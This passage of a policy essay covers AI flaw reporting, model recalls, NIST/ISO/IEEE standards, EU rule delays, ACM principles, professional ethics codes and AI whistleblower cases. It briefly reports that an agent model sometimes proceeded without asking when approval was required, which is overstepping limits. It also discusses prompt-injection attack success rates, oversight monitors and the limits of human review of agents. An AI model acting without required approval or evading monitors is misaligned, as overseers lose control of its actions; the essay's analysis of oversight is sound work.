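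Existing arrangements cover parts of this. The incident databases are public, but developers don't run them and don't have to respond. Feedback forms reach the developer, but users can't see whether others have reported the same problem. Some companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who find certain flaws. OpenAI publishes misalignment cases but chooses which ones to include. In 2025, Wan and colleagues added seven indicators on monitoring after release to their index, including whether a company has a process for reporting flaws and whether it discloses incidents of misuse.

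### Protecting the people who look for flaws

Many flaws are discovered only because an outsider deliberately looks for them. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot give dangerous advice may be breaking the company's terms of use, and the company can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. California's expert report of June 2025 found that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers, according to Mondaq. The report called for a safe harbour to protect people who test in good faith from such retaliation. It also recommended a government system for reporting incidents, like those in aviation and health care, which developers would have to use and users could choose to use.

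Longpre and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules of conduct for the researchers who file reports. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, not just conventional security flaws, and would promise legal protection to researchers who followed the rules. A shared system would pass each report to every developer and deployer it might concern.

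Attackers may claim to be researchers, but rules of conduct can help a company tell them apart. It could require testers to use their own accounts, stop as soon as they reach someone else's data, and report a flaw before publishing it. A company's promise not to sue doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, so a tester whose experiment reached a system like the Medicare portal would need protection in law.

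The case for a shared system depends on how often one flaw affects several models. Such overlap is likely because developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods, and some train new models on the output of older ones. Many products also run on the same underlying model, so a flaw in that model can appear in all of them.

Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has compared models from several developers on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, but was still compromised within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was compromised 94.3% of the time. Developers should hear about such attacks when they are reported on other models. Because vulnerability varies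 this much, each developer also has to test its own model to find out how serious the problem is.

### Recalling a model

Sometimes a correction would take too long and the developer has to withdraw the model. This can be quick with a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers. OpenAI replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in about 24 hours, and users didn't have to do anything, whereas a carmaker has to find the owners and persuade them to visit a garage. But a deployer's product may stop working properly when the model behind it changes overnight, and outside researchers can't study the fault unless the developer keeps the old version available to them.

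Other developers release a model's weights for anyone to download and run. If the model has a fault, they can take down the download page, publish a repaired version and urge people to switch, but they can't delete copies on other people's machines. If 100,000 people have the model and 95% of them replace it, 5,000 copies of the faulty version remain in use. People who want the fault have a reason to keep that version, so they are likely to be overrepresented among the remaining users.

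Li and colleagues studied tools that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Wherever they could identify the underlying model, it was an openly released one such as Stable Diffusion. A developer who regrets releasing a model this way can't see who is running such a tool, and users can remove safeguards from their own copies.

Openly released weights do have advantages for correction. Researchers can test them without an account that a company might close, and a hospital can repair its own copy without waiting for the developer. These benefits are greatest for faults that users want fixed. If some users want to abuse an ability, the developer has to find the problem before releasing the weights, because it can't recall them after someone reports it.

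## Technical standards and the time they take

A hospital that adopts a chatbot did not train the underlying model and will probably never speak to anyone who did. The same model may run in thousands of other products whose makers know equally little about its training. A developer with 5,000 such customers won't answer a different list of questions from each one. A technical standard gives them all one procedure, or one list of what a record must contain. A buyer can write the standard into a contract, an auditor can check a company's practice against it, and a court can treat it as evidence of what careful companies do. A developer's own safety policy is much less useful for these purposes because each company writes its own and can change it without anyone else's agreement.

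Standards can also settle how companies divide responsibilities. Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, points out that AI products usually come from a chain of companies: data providers, model developers, firms that adapt the models, and deployers. Without an agreed division, a hospital may assume that the developer blocks dangerous medical advice while the developer assumes that the hospital does. Yoo sees standards mainly as a way to make such chains work, and expects many of the risks to shrink as a side effect. That is plausible for faults that arise between companies, but less so for a dangerous ability already in the model.

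### Three instruments

NIST, the US standards institute, offers its guidance for free. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the generative AI profile, adapts an earlier general framework to generative AI. It lists 12 risks, including confabulation (NIST's word for hallucination), leaks of private data and help with biological weapons. It suggests 212 actions: 58 on governing an organisation's use of AI, 39 on mapping the risks, 72 on measuring them and 43 on managing them. Users pick the risks that matter for their product and the actions that fit their role. Nobody checks the result, and NIST issues no certificate.

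ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023, requires more of its users. It covers an organisation's management system, meaning how it runs its AI work. The organisation writes an AI policy, makes named people responsible, assesses risks and effects on the people concerned, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. It can then pay an outside certification body, which must meet separate standards, to examine the documents and check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

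The third organisation, the IEEE, is an engineers' association with more than 400,000 members. Its standards arm, IEEE SA, published the *Communique of the IEEE Standards Association on Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2023) eight days before the ACM's statement, and was more optimistic about existing tools. IEEE SA feared that flawed systems would become part of daily life before safeguards were ready, but thought that standards it had been developing for several years could address many of the problems under debate. Its example was P7009, a project on how autonomous systems can fail safely.

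The IEEE's project P3395 deals more directly with safeguards for AI models. Its group of volunteers first met in November 2023, three days after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. A year later, they had no standard for users to follow, but they had published *AI Horizon Scanning* (2024), the first of several white papers meant to inform one. The paper discusses the faulty CrowdStrike security update that hit almost 10 million computers in July 2024. No AI was involved, but the group thinks the incident shows what could happen when many organisations depend on the same automated system.

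### A hospital follows the NIST profile

Suppose the hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions before an operation, such as when to stop eating and which medicines to take that morning. A supplier has built it on a developer's general-purpose model. Using the NIST profile, the hospital would proceed roughly like this:

1. Staff go through the 12 risks and choose those a patient could face. Confabulation comes first, since a patient who wrongly takes a blood thinner could bleed heavily. They also include leaks of health data, patients trusting the chatbot too much, worse answers in some languages, and parts from suppliers that nobody has vetted.
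2. Before testing, managers set the minimum performance for a launch. They decide to accept no more than one dangerous answer in 1,000.
3. Lawyers negotiate a contract that lets the hospital examine the supplier's processes, requires notice of serious incidents, and settles who is liable, including after the model changes.
4. Staff read the developer's system card and the supplier's own documents.
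5. Anaesthetists compare the chatbot's answers with correct ones they have written themselves, and testers try to trick it.
6. The hospital makes sure that it can switch the chatbot off and that nurses can take over by telephone.
7. After launch, staff record errors and near misses. They also watch for new uses, such as patients asking about chest pain, and test the chatbot again if they find one.

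The second step determines much of the time the fifth takes. To be 95% confident that dangerous answers are rarer than one in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 test answers with no dangerous ones among them. If an anaesthetist spends two minutes on each, that takes 100 hours. The hospital would have to repeat at least some of this work whenever the supplier changed the model.

Under the profile, the hospital decides whether a limit of one in 1,000 is strict enough. Yoo wants standards to define acceptable risk by comparison with realistic alternatives instead of aiming for zero. If nurses on the telephone give a dangerous answer once in 500 calls, a chatbot that met its limit would be an improvement, provided patients trusted both equally. To make this comparison, the hospital would also have to measure the nurses' errors, which few hospitals will have done.

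Even a hospital that carries out every step can check only some of what it needs to know:

| Subject | What the hospital can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Answers to its own test questions | Whether the developer will announce every change to the model |
| Privacy | Which data it sends and what the contract allows | What the supplier and developer actually keep |
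| Languages | Answers in the languages its patients speak | How well the training data covered those languages |
| Security | Whether its own testers can trick the chatbot | Whether anyone tampered with the model or its training data |
| Incidents | Its own records and patients' complaints | Faults that other customers have reported |

Contracts can reduce the need for trust, but a hospital's contract binds the supplier, which may have little influence over the developer. The developer may not have answers either, since, according to NIST, training data can be too large for people to vet and faults can be hard to trace to any one component.

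The developer can't simply do the hospital's tests for it. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, while validation checks whether it suits its intended use, so the tester has to know who will use it and for what. The developer usually doesn't understand the patients, and the hospital doesn't understand the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that large AI developers support, also accepts that testers can assess some risks only in the finished application. In its comments on the outline, it therefore asked for separate guidance on testing models and testing the systems built on them.

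Responsibility for handling incidents is also unsettled. In 2024, the profile advised deployers to plan for failures of other companies' AI and to decide who would respond. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. (SI, for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) People at the workshop wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Until NIST or someone else settles these responsibilities, the hospital has to negotiate them with each supplier.

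### What a certificate proves

The hospital might save itself some work by choosing a supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate would show that an outside body had found that the supplier had a working system for managing AI risks, but not that the chatbot's answers were safe, because the standard lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk. One supplier might tolerate one dangerous answer in 100 and another only one in 10,000. Both could receive a certificate if they wrote down their limits, tested against them and acted on the results.

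A company may also obtain a certificate for only one department or group of products, so the hospital would have to check that it covered the chatbot. The certification body returns once a year, and the supplier may replace the model several times between visits. The auditors would look at how the supplier handled those changes, probably by examining a sample, but they would not test every version.

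Procedures still matter a great deal. Before the Hugging Face attack, a competent auditor might have asked OpenAI who had to switch on its reasoning monitors and who could stop a test after an alert, and might have found the answers unclear. A certificate is therefore some evidence that a company will notice a bad result and act on it, but the hospital needs separate evidence about how often bad results occur.

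### Three years for an international standard

A new ISO standard normally goes through six stages. Members of a committee vote on a proposal, a working group writes a draft, and the committee discusses successive versions until it reaches broad agreement. ISO's national members then have 12 weeks to vote on the draft and send comments. If the comments lead to technical changes, there is a final eight-week vote before ISO publishes the standard. ISO says the whole process usually takes about three years.

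Much of that time goes into answering objections from companies, governments and researchers with different interests. This makes the standard more widely acceptable and harder for a developer that took part to dismiss as uninformed. But the two votes alone take 20 weeks. Recently, the leading model has kept its lead for a median of seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change almost three times during the voting and about 22 times in three years.

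Some clauses of a standard can stay useful after the leading model changes, though. The timing measure used earlier for reviews also applies to a single clause, with its useful life counted from the day work on it begins. A clause prescribing a test that models will outgrow in two years is out of date before a three-year process ends. But a requirement that companies set a passing standard before they test may remain sensible for 15 years, and the process takes up only a fifth of that time.

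In 2024 the NIST profile reported research showing that language models gave minimal help in planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offers. NIST limited that finding to the models of the time, so applying it to a model released in 2026 would require new tests. The profile's advice to keep testing for such abilities has lasted better.

NIST finished the profile much faster than ISO finishes a standard. Biden's order gave it 270 days, and it published on the last of them. NIST consulted widely, but it could work quickly because it did not need agreement from national standards bodies. It also limited the profile to risks with existing evidence, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That was reasonable for a guide to present use, but it excluded much of the catastrophic harm that concerned the ACM's council.

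### Europe postpones its rules

Delay matters more when a law depends on the standard. The EU's AI Act sets only general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. For example, a company must manage risks and use suitable data, but the Act doesn't specify which tests to run. European standards are supposed to supply that detail, and authorities presume that a company following them meets the requirements the standards cover.

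In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these standards by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the first high-risk duties, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The final law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved those duties to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

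The late standards gave the Commission a good reason for the delay, since companies would otherwise have had to guess what compliance required. Small companies would have suffered most because they can't afford as much legal advice. But there was also political pressure to relax the rules. Yoo treats the proposal as part of a wider move to promote growth, influenced by Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. That report used the AI Act as a main example of regulation holding back productivity. It's hard to tell whether the duties would have started on time if the standards had been ready.

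The postponement also gives companies an incentive to slow the standards down. Companies that will have to meet the duties help write the standards, and they have now seen that a late standard can lead to a later deadline. This could slow the work even if nobody delays deliberately, since a committee member who is in no hurry can raise another objection. The AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. That would weaken the incentive, but the Commission would lose some of the technical knowledge and industry support that committees provide.

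### How standards could keep up

NIST's outline on testing uses the simplest remedy, which is to standardise the process and leave out most technical detail. NIST concluded that the field was moving too fast for anything more specific. The planned standard would define terms, help organisations set objectives and choose methods, and describe the methods in an appendix. A standard like this goes out of date slowly, but companies can comply with it by doing very different amounts of work. For example, a supplier that ran 50 test questions and one that ran 3,000 might both have chosen a method that matched their stated objective.

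The Frontier Model Forum wanted the future standard to contain more detail on advanced general-purpose models. It compared them with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, which has narrow inputs and outputs and well-understood risks, so testers know fairly well what to look for. With a general-purpose model, nobody can list all the abilities in advance. The request is reasonable. The forum also recommended that NIST draw on practices described in the forum's own reports. Its member companies know more than almost anyone about testing these models, but they would be helping to write the rules for judging their own products.

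A different remedy is to publish drafts early. In its "zero drafts" project, announced in March 2025, NIST collects comments from anyone interested, writes as complete a draft as it can, and then submits it to a standards body. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* shows that NIST offered four topics and took up two, public documentation and testing. One of the other two was a common vocabulary for the parts of an AI system and the organisations involved, which might have helped the hospital and its supplier divide up their responsibilities.

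The first draft, on documentation, appeared in July 2026, and NIST accepted comments until 16 September. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) describes it as a set of practical templates for recording facts about datasets and models. The hospital could ask its supplier to have the developer complete these templates without waiting for an international standard. However, the hospital may learn less about the chatbot as a whole, because NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) proposed leaving out documentation of complete systems, which are what hospitals buy.

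Publishing early also doesn't remove the later steps. NIST took 16 months to get from the announcement to the first full draft. It intends to send its drafts to the US committee that takes part in ISO's work on AI, which may or may not propose them as international projects. If the documentation draft reached ISO in early 2027 and took two years instead of the usual three, the standard would still not appear until early 2029. Once the draft was at ISO, NIST would have no more say than an ordinary contributor, and the committee could rewrite the templates. If it did, companies that had adopted the draft would have to change their records. In the meantime, they could advertise compliance with a document that no standards body had approved.

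Codes that are revised often, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models could be, would cover new risks sooner, but deployers would have to keep checking what had changed. If a new version appeared every 26 weeks and a hospital needed 12 weeks to adjust its contracts and tests, it would be up to date only about half the time. Frequent revision also favours large companies, which can afford to send someone to every meeting.

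Whoever controls the revisions can also change a code for reasons unrelated to technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which was always meant to be a living document, now carries a notice that the White House has told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. If NIST made the same changes to the generative AI profile, they could affect its sections on false information, harmful bias and environmental impact. The bias section covers the risk that a model works worse in some languages, so a hospital whose contract referred to "the current version" might lose its right to a test that its patients need. Documents that are easy to revise can also go unrevised, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the July 2024 profile as the current one in mid-2026.

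A sensible compromise would be to keep the procedure in an international standard, which is slow to change, and the tests in a separate list that experts update several times a year. An appendix to the standard would not work, because ISO's members would have to vote on changes to it too. Another organisation would have to maintain the list, and contracts would have to refer to a dated version so that suppliers knew which tests they had agreed to pass. That organisation would need up-to-date knowledge of the models, which developers can supply most easily, and enough money of its own to be able to reject the developers' advice.

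## Principles and codes of conduct from professional bodies

A professional body such as the ACM could do some of that work. Many of its members understand the models, and it earns most of its money from conferences, publications and membership fees, not from AI developers. However, its 2023 statement consists of eight principles and contains no tests. ACM SIGAI described the principles as consistent with the ACM's code of ethics and certain to change along with the technology.

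### The eight principles

The ACM addressed some of the principles to legislators and others to providers, the companies that offer generative AI systems.

| Principle | What the ACM wants, and from whom | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on deployment and use | Legislators restrict harmful uses; providers assess risks; high-risk systems need a human in the loop and agreement on their benefits | The EU ranks systems by risk, but its high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later |
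| Ownership | Legislators update intellectual property law | EU rightsholders can reserve their works against commercial data mining; US courts decide case by case |
| Control of personal data | Providers let people opt out of the use of their data | Europeans can object to some uses, and some chatbots offer a setting |
| Correctability | Providers keep public records of errors | Only scattered parts exist |
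| Transparency | Providers and deployers disclose conspicuously that a product uses generative AI | Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI unless it is obvious |
| Auditability and contestability | Providers record models, data and outputs so that people can check or challenge them | EU logging duties for high-risk systems also start in December 2027 or later |
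| Environmental impact | Experts agree on how to measure it, and providers reduce it | EU developers must document the energy use of general-purpose models, but mostly for regulators |
| Security and privacy | Providers guard against new kinds of attack and data leak | Hidden instructions in documents still defeat even the best models some of the time |

Europe has put more of this into law than the United States. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that bills in Congress to protect personal data and set safeguards for high-risk AI failed despite bipartisan support. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was still reworking the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI developers.

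Some of the principles would be hard to satisfy under any law. On ownership, the ACM wanted to protect human creation without closing off too much data, as Baker Botts' *Computer scientists release guidelines for developing and using generative AI* explains. Those aims conflict whenever an author objects to training. In 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. The ruling didn't help authors who objected only to a model learning from their work.

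Opting out also works much better before training than afterwards. A developer can remove a patient's blog from the next training set but can't easily remove what a trained model has learned from it, and hospitals may use that model for years.

The ACM's transparency principle is broader than the EU's chatbot rule. Both would require the hospital's chatbot to identify itself to patients. The tool that summarises notes for doctors doesn't interact with patients, so the chatbot rule wouldn't require anyone to tell them about it. The ACM wants disclosure to the "appropriate" people, who could well include patients.

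The ACM asked for less on environmental impact than on any other principle, and with good reason. If training a model takes 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, that adds half a watt-hour to each request if the model serves 100 billion requests before the developer retires it, but five watt-hours if it serves 10 billion. A developer could therefore cut its reported training energy per request tenfold by assuming a longer life for the model, which is why the ACM wanted experts to agree on a method first.

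### A human in the loop

The ACM's strictest demand in the statement, made in the first principle, is that nobody should operate a high-risk system unless it has adequate safeguards, including a "human in the loop", and there is a clear consensus among the relevant stakeholders that the benefits will substantially outweigh the harms.

It did not specify who the stakeholders are or how to establish a consensus. For the hospital's chatbot, they might be patients, nurses, anaesthetists, managers, the insurer and the supplier. If all six groups had to agree, and each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chatbot would have only a 26% chance of approval (0.8⁶). A majority vote would make approval easier, but five groups that bear none of the risk could outvote patients who speak a language the chatbot handles badly.

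Local authorities deal with a similar problem when they decide whether to approve a new building. They hear the neighbours but don't give them a veto. A public agency could do the same for high-risk AI, though it would have to decide how much harm to a few people outweighs convenience for many. Under the EU's AI Act, companies will assess most kinds of high-risk system themselves. For a frontier model with a billion users, no agency could hear more than a tiny sample of those affected, and in practice the developer's executives decide.

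In the strict sense, a human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. If patients ask a hospital's chatbot 200 questions a night and a nurse spends two minutes checking each answer, the checking takes almost seven hours, so the chatbot has little advantage over having the nurse answer patients by telephone.

Agents make this worse because they work quickly and for long periods. If an agent takes 500 actions in three hours, a supervisor who spends 30 seconds on each one would need more than four hours to review them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents exchanged about 70,000 messages in a week. Reading them all at ten seconds each would have taken one person 194 hours, nearly five working weeks.

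A company can limit human approval to actions that software flags as risky. The supervisor then has time to think, but never sees the dangerous actions that the software misses. An agent can also do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless. Alternatively, a person can watch the agent and intervene when necessary. The EU's rules for high-risk systems take this approach. They require that the people overseeing a system be able to understand, override and stop it, but not that they approve everything it does. Such oversight needs someone who will act quickly, but in September OpenAI let a run continue for hours after an alert.

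The ACM's demand is most workable for actions that are hard to undo. An agent could search files and draft replies on its own, but would need a person's approval to delete patient records or enter another organisation's system. The company would have to enforce this by withholding the necessary passwords. Telling the agent to ask first would not be enough, because GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went ahead when it should have asked.

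The ACM's newer statements focus more on agents, including the unsettled question of who is accountable for what they do. Keeping a human in the loop does not necessarily settle it, because it makes little sense to hold a supervisor responsible for an action they had only 30 seconds to judge.

### How a code of conduct works

The principles describe how systems and companies should behave, while a code of conduct applies to individual members of a profession, who agree on norms and each accept a duty to follow them. If a member breaks a norm, others can complain, and the professional body can investigate and impose a sanction.

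The ACM's code, last revised in 2018, requires members to avoid harm and thoroughly evaluate the risks of the systems they work on. It is stricter about machine learning, requiring that a system be reassessed often or not deployed if its future risks cannot be reliably predicted. Few developers could claim to predict a frontier model's risks reliably, so a conscientious member would insist on at least frequent reassessment.

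The ACM also shares a code with the IEEE's Computer Society, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*. Its preamble warns that aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty", so the full version includes more specific duties, such as that engineers approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe.

Enforcement is much weaker. The ACM can investigate a complaint against a member and, at worst, expel that person. The IEEE can censure, suspend or expel members. Neither can fine a company or stop it from releasing a model. Expulsion would embarrass a prominent researcher, but nobody needs to belong to either society to train a model, and these penalties don't affect engineers who never joined.

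The ACM has more influence over people who want to publish with it. ACM RESPECT's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools* explains to people submitting papers to that conference that the ACM's authorship policy allows authors to create content with generative AI but requires them to disclose it fully. An academic who needs the publication has a strong reason to comply.

### Does reading the code change decisions?

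A code might still work without sanctions if it changed what people thought was right. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience.

The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was built on the ACM code, and they saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, seven inspired by questions on a programmers' website and four taken from an earlier study of business students. In one, a developer could either download company data to a personal drive to continue working at home or stay late at the office. Participants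 chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made cars run cleanly only during official tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

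None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case would write the software in question. McNamara and colleagues suggest that teaching developers about real scandals may work better than giving them a code of ethics. That is worth trying, but students who remember such a scandal may already have cared more about ethics.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. In a dilemma about a responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, compared with 59% of those who did not. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +31 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size would have required about 225 professionals in each group, at least four times as many as the experiment had.

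The comparison group had also just read about the company's strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the ACM's code with a general appeal to ethics, and both may have influenced people. It also measured intentions, and participants did not have a salary at stake as a real developer would. In other fields, several experiments found that codes reduced unethical decisions, while others found no effect. NC State (2018) reported that Murphy-Hill still thought an up-to-date code admirable but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

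### A reason to refuse

A code can also help someone who already knows what is right. If a manager tells an engineer to start a hacking test with the monitors switched off, an engineer who objects alone may just seem difficult, but one who can cite a rule that everyone on the team has accepted puts the manager in a weaker position. This depends on colleagues knowing the rule, and only 39 of the 105 professionals in the 2018 experiment knew beforehand that the ACM had a code of ethics.

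Courts can also use codes. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate a clear public policy, and that a professional code can sometimes express such a policy. The doctor who brought the case lost, partly because the court did not find a clear enough rule in the Hippocratic oath. An engineer relying on a general duty to avoid harm might have the same difficulty.

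A professional body can also support its members in court. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system dismissed three engineers who had reported their doubts about its automatic train controls to a board member. Later that year a train ran off the end of the track at Fremont. When the engineers sued, the IEEE filed a brief arguing that an engineer's contract implies a duty to protect the public. The engineers settled, so no court ruled on that argument.

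### Employees act together

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to deliberately pace that work. An early version had 1,171 signatories. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, later put the number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier laboratory staff.

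*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, emphasises that the signatories asked for a way to slow down later, rather than a slowdown now. That made it easier for people who disagreed to sign. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

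A personal code cannot stop a company from reassigning work on a dangerous model when one engineer refuses it, or a rival from continuing when the whole company refuses. The statement addresses this problem by asking for common rules, and the thousand people making that request at least show governments that the concern is widespread inside the industry.

The employees' call for a slowdown is weaker evidence that employees can defy their employers. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably, while Meta declined to comment. Signing was probably safe for most employees, and it did not commit them to anything in their own work.

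### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. They were Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

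Two of the three fired researchers had worked closely with outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. In the researchers' open letter, he said he had followed company policy when he talked to the evaluators. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

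Wang gave a different account, saying OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, she says that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

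OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, but it did not specify the breach. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. All three researchers had publicly voiced alarm about AI, and Korbak wrote in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Criticism alone was apparently not enough to get him dismissed at that point. However, the researchers gave specific answers to specific accusations, while OpenAI's most serious accusation remained vague. thezvi, who is otherwise sceptical of the company, concedes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that there may be legal reasons for this.

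The ACM code would not resolve the dispute. Members should report signs of danger, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. But they must also keep confidences unless they have evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code. They may disclose that evidence only to "appropriate authorities", and METR was just an invited evaluator. OpenAI could cite the duty of confidentiality while the researchers cited the duty to report, and the ACM has no power to make the company show its evidence.

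The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In their letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they worried that former colleagues no longer knew what was allowed. If so, evaluators will learn less from staff, even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. Twenty House Democrats later asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

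### What whistleblower law adds

A professional body can tell engineers to report a danger, but only the law can make an employer compensate or reinstate someone it punished for doing so. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this leaves a large gap in AI, where much of what worries employees is legal. They describe how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, not because a law required it to.

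California's SB 53 fills part of the gap. It protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway, so it could not rely on an unspecified breach of trust.

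Late amendments narrowed the whistleblower protection in California's AI law, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law covers employees whose job is to assess or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, but not, for example, a salesperson who sees an alarming test result. It also excludes contractors and former employees, though the governor's panel of November 2026 recommended adding them.

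The three OpenAI researchers might have qualified for protection under SB 53 because they worked on safety. But the law protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who can act on them. That excludes conversations with METR, though Balesni's discussions with board members might count if they concerned a catastrophic danger.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect more people. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a danger to the public, according to the Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026,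 but it was still pending in November. Utah considered giving AI whistleblowers a right to sue as part of a broader safety bill, but Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

Legislators could also add approved evaluators to the list of people who may receive a protected report. An employee could then show an evaluator the records of a failed test without first deciding whether the danger was serious enough for the attorney general. The law would need to require evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential, and the company could still dismiss someone who passed information to a competitor.

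## Licensing AI engineers and malpractice liability

Whistleblower law can protect engineers after they report a danger, but it doesn't let them stop the work. Licensing might, if only licensed people could build commercial AI systems and they could lose their licences for breaking the profession's rules. An employer who wanted a rule broken couldn't then just give the job to someone else, because that person would also risk losing their licence.

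In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes regulating AI engineering like medicine, with accredited degrees, compulsory licences, detailed standards, disciplinary hearings and malpractice liability.

### What the licence would require

Sharma proposes that anyone who builds AI products commercially should need a licence. She exempts research laboratories and open-source communities because, she argues, people who explore the technology aren't offering a service to the public, just as medical researchers aren't practising medicine. A new federal board would define AI engineering. Training a model would count, but she leaves the board to decide whether compiling the data or testing the model should too. The board could also create several grades of licence, as health care does for doctors and nurse practitioners.

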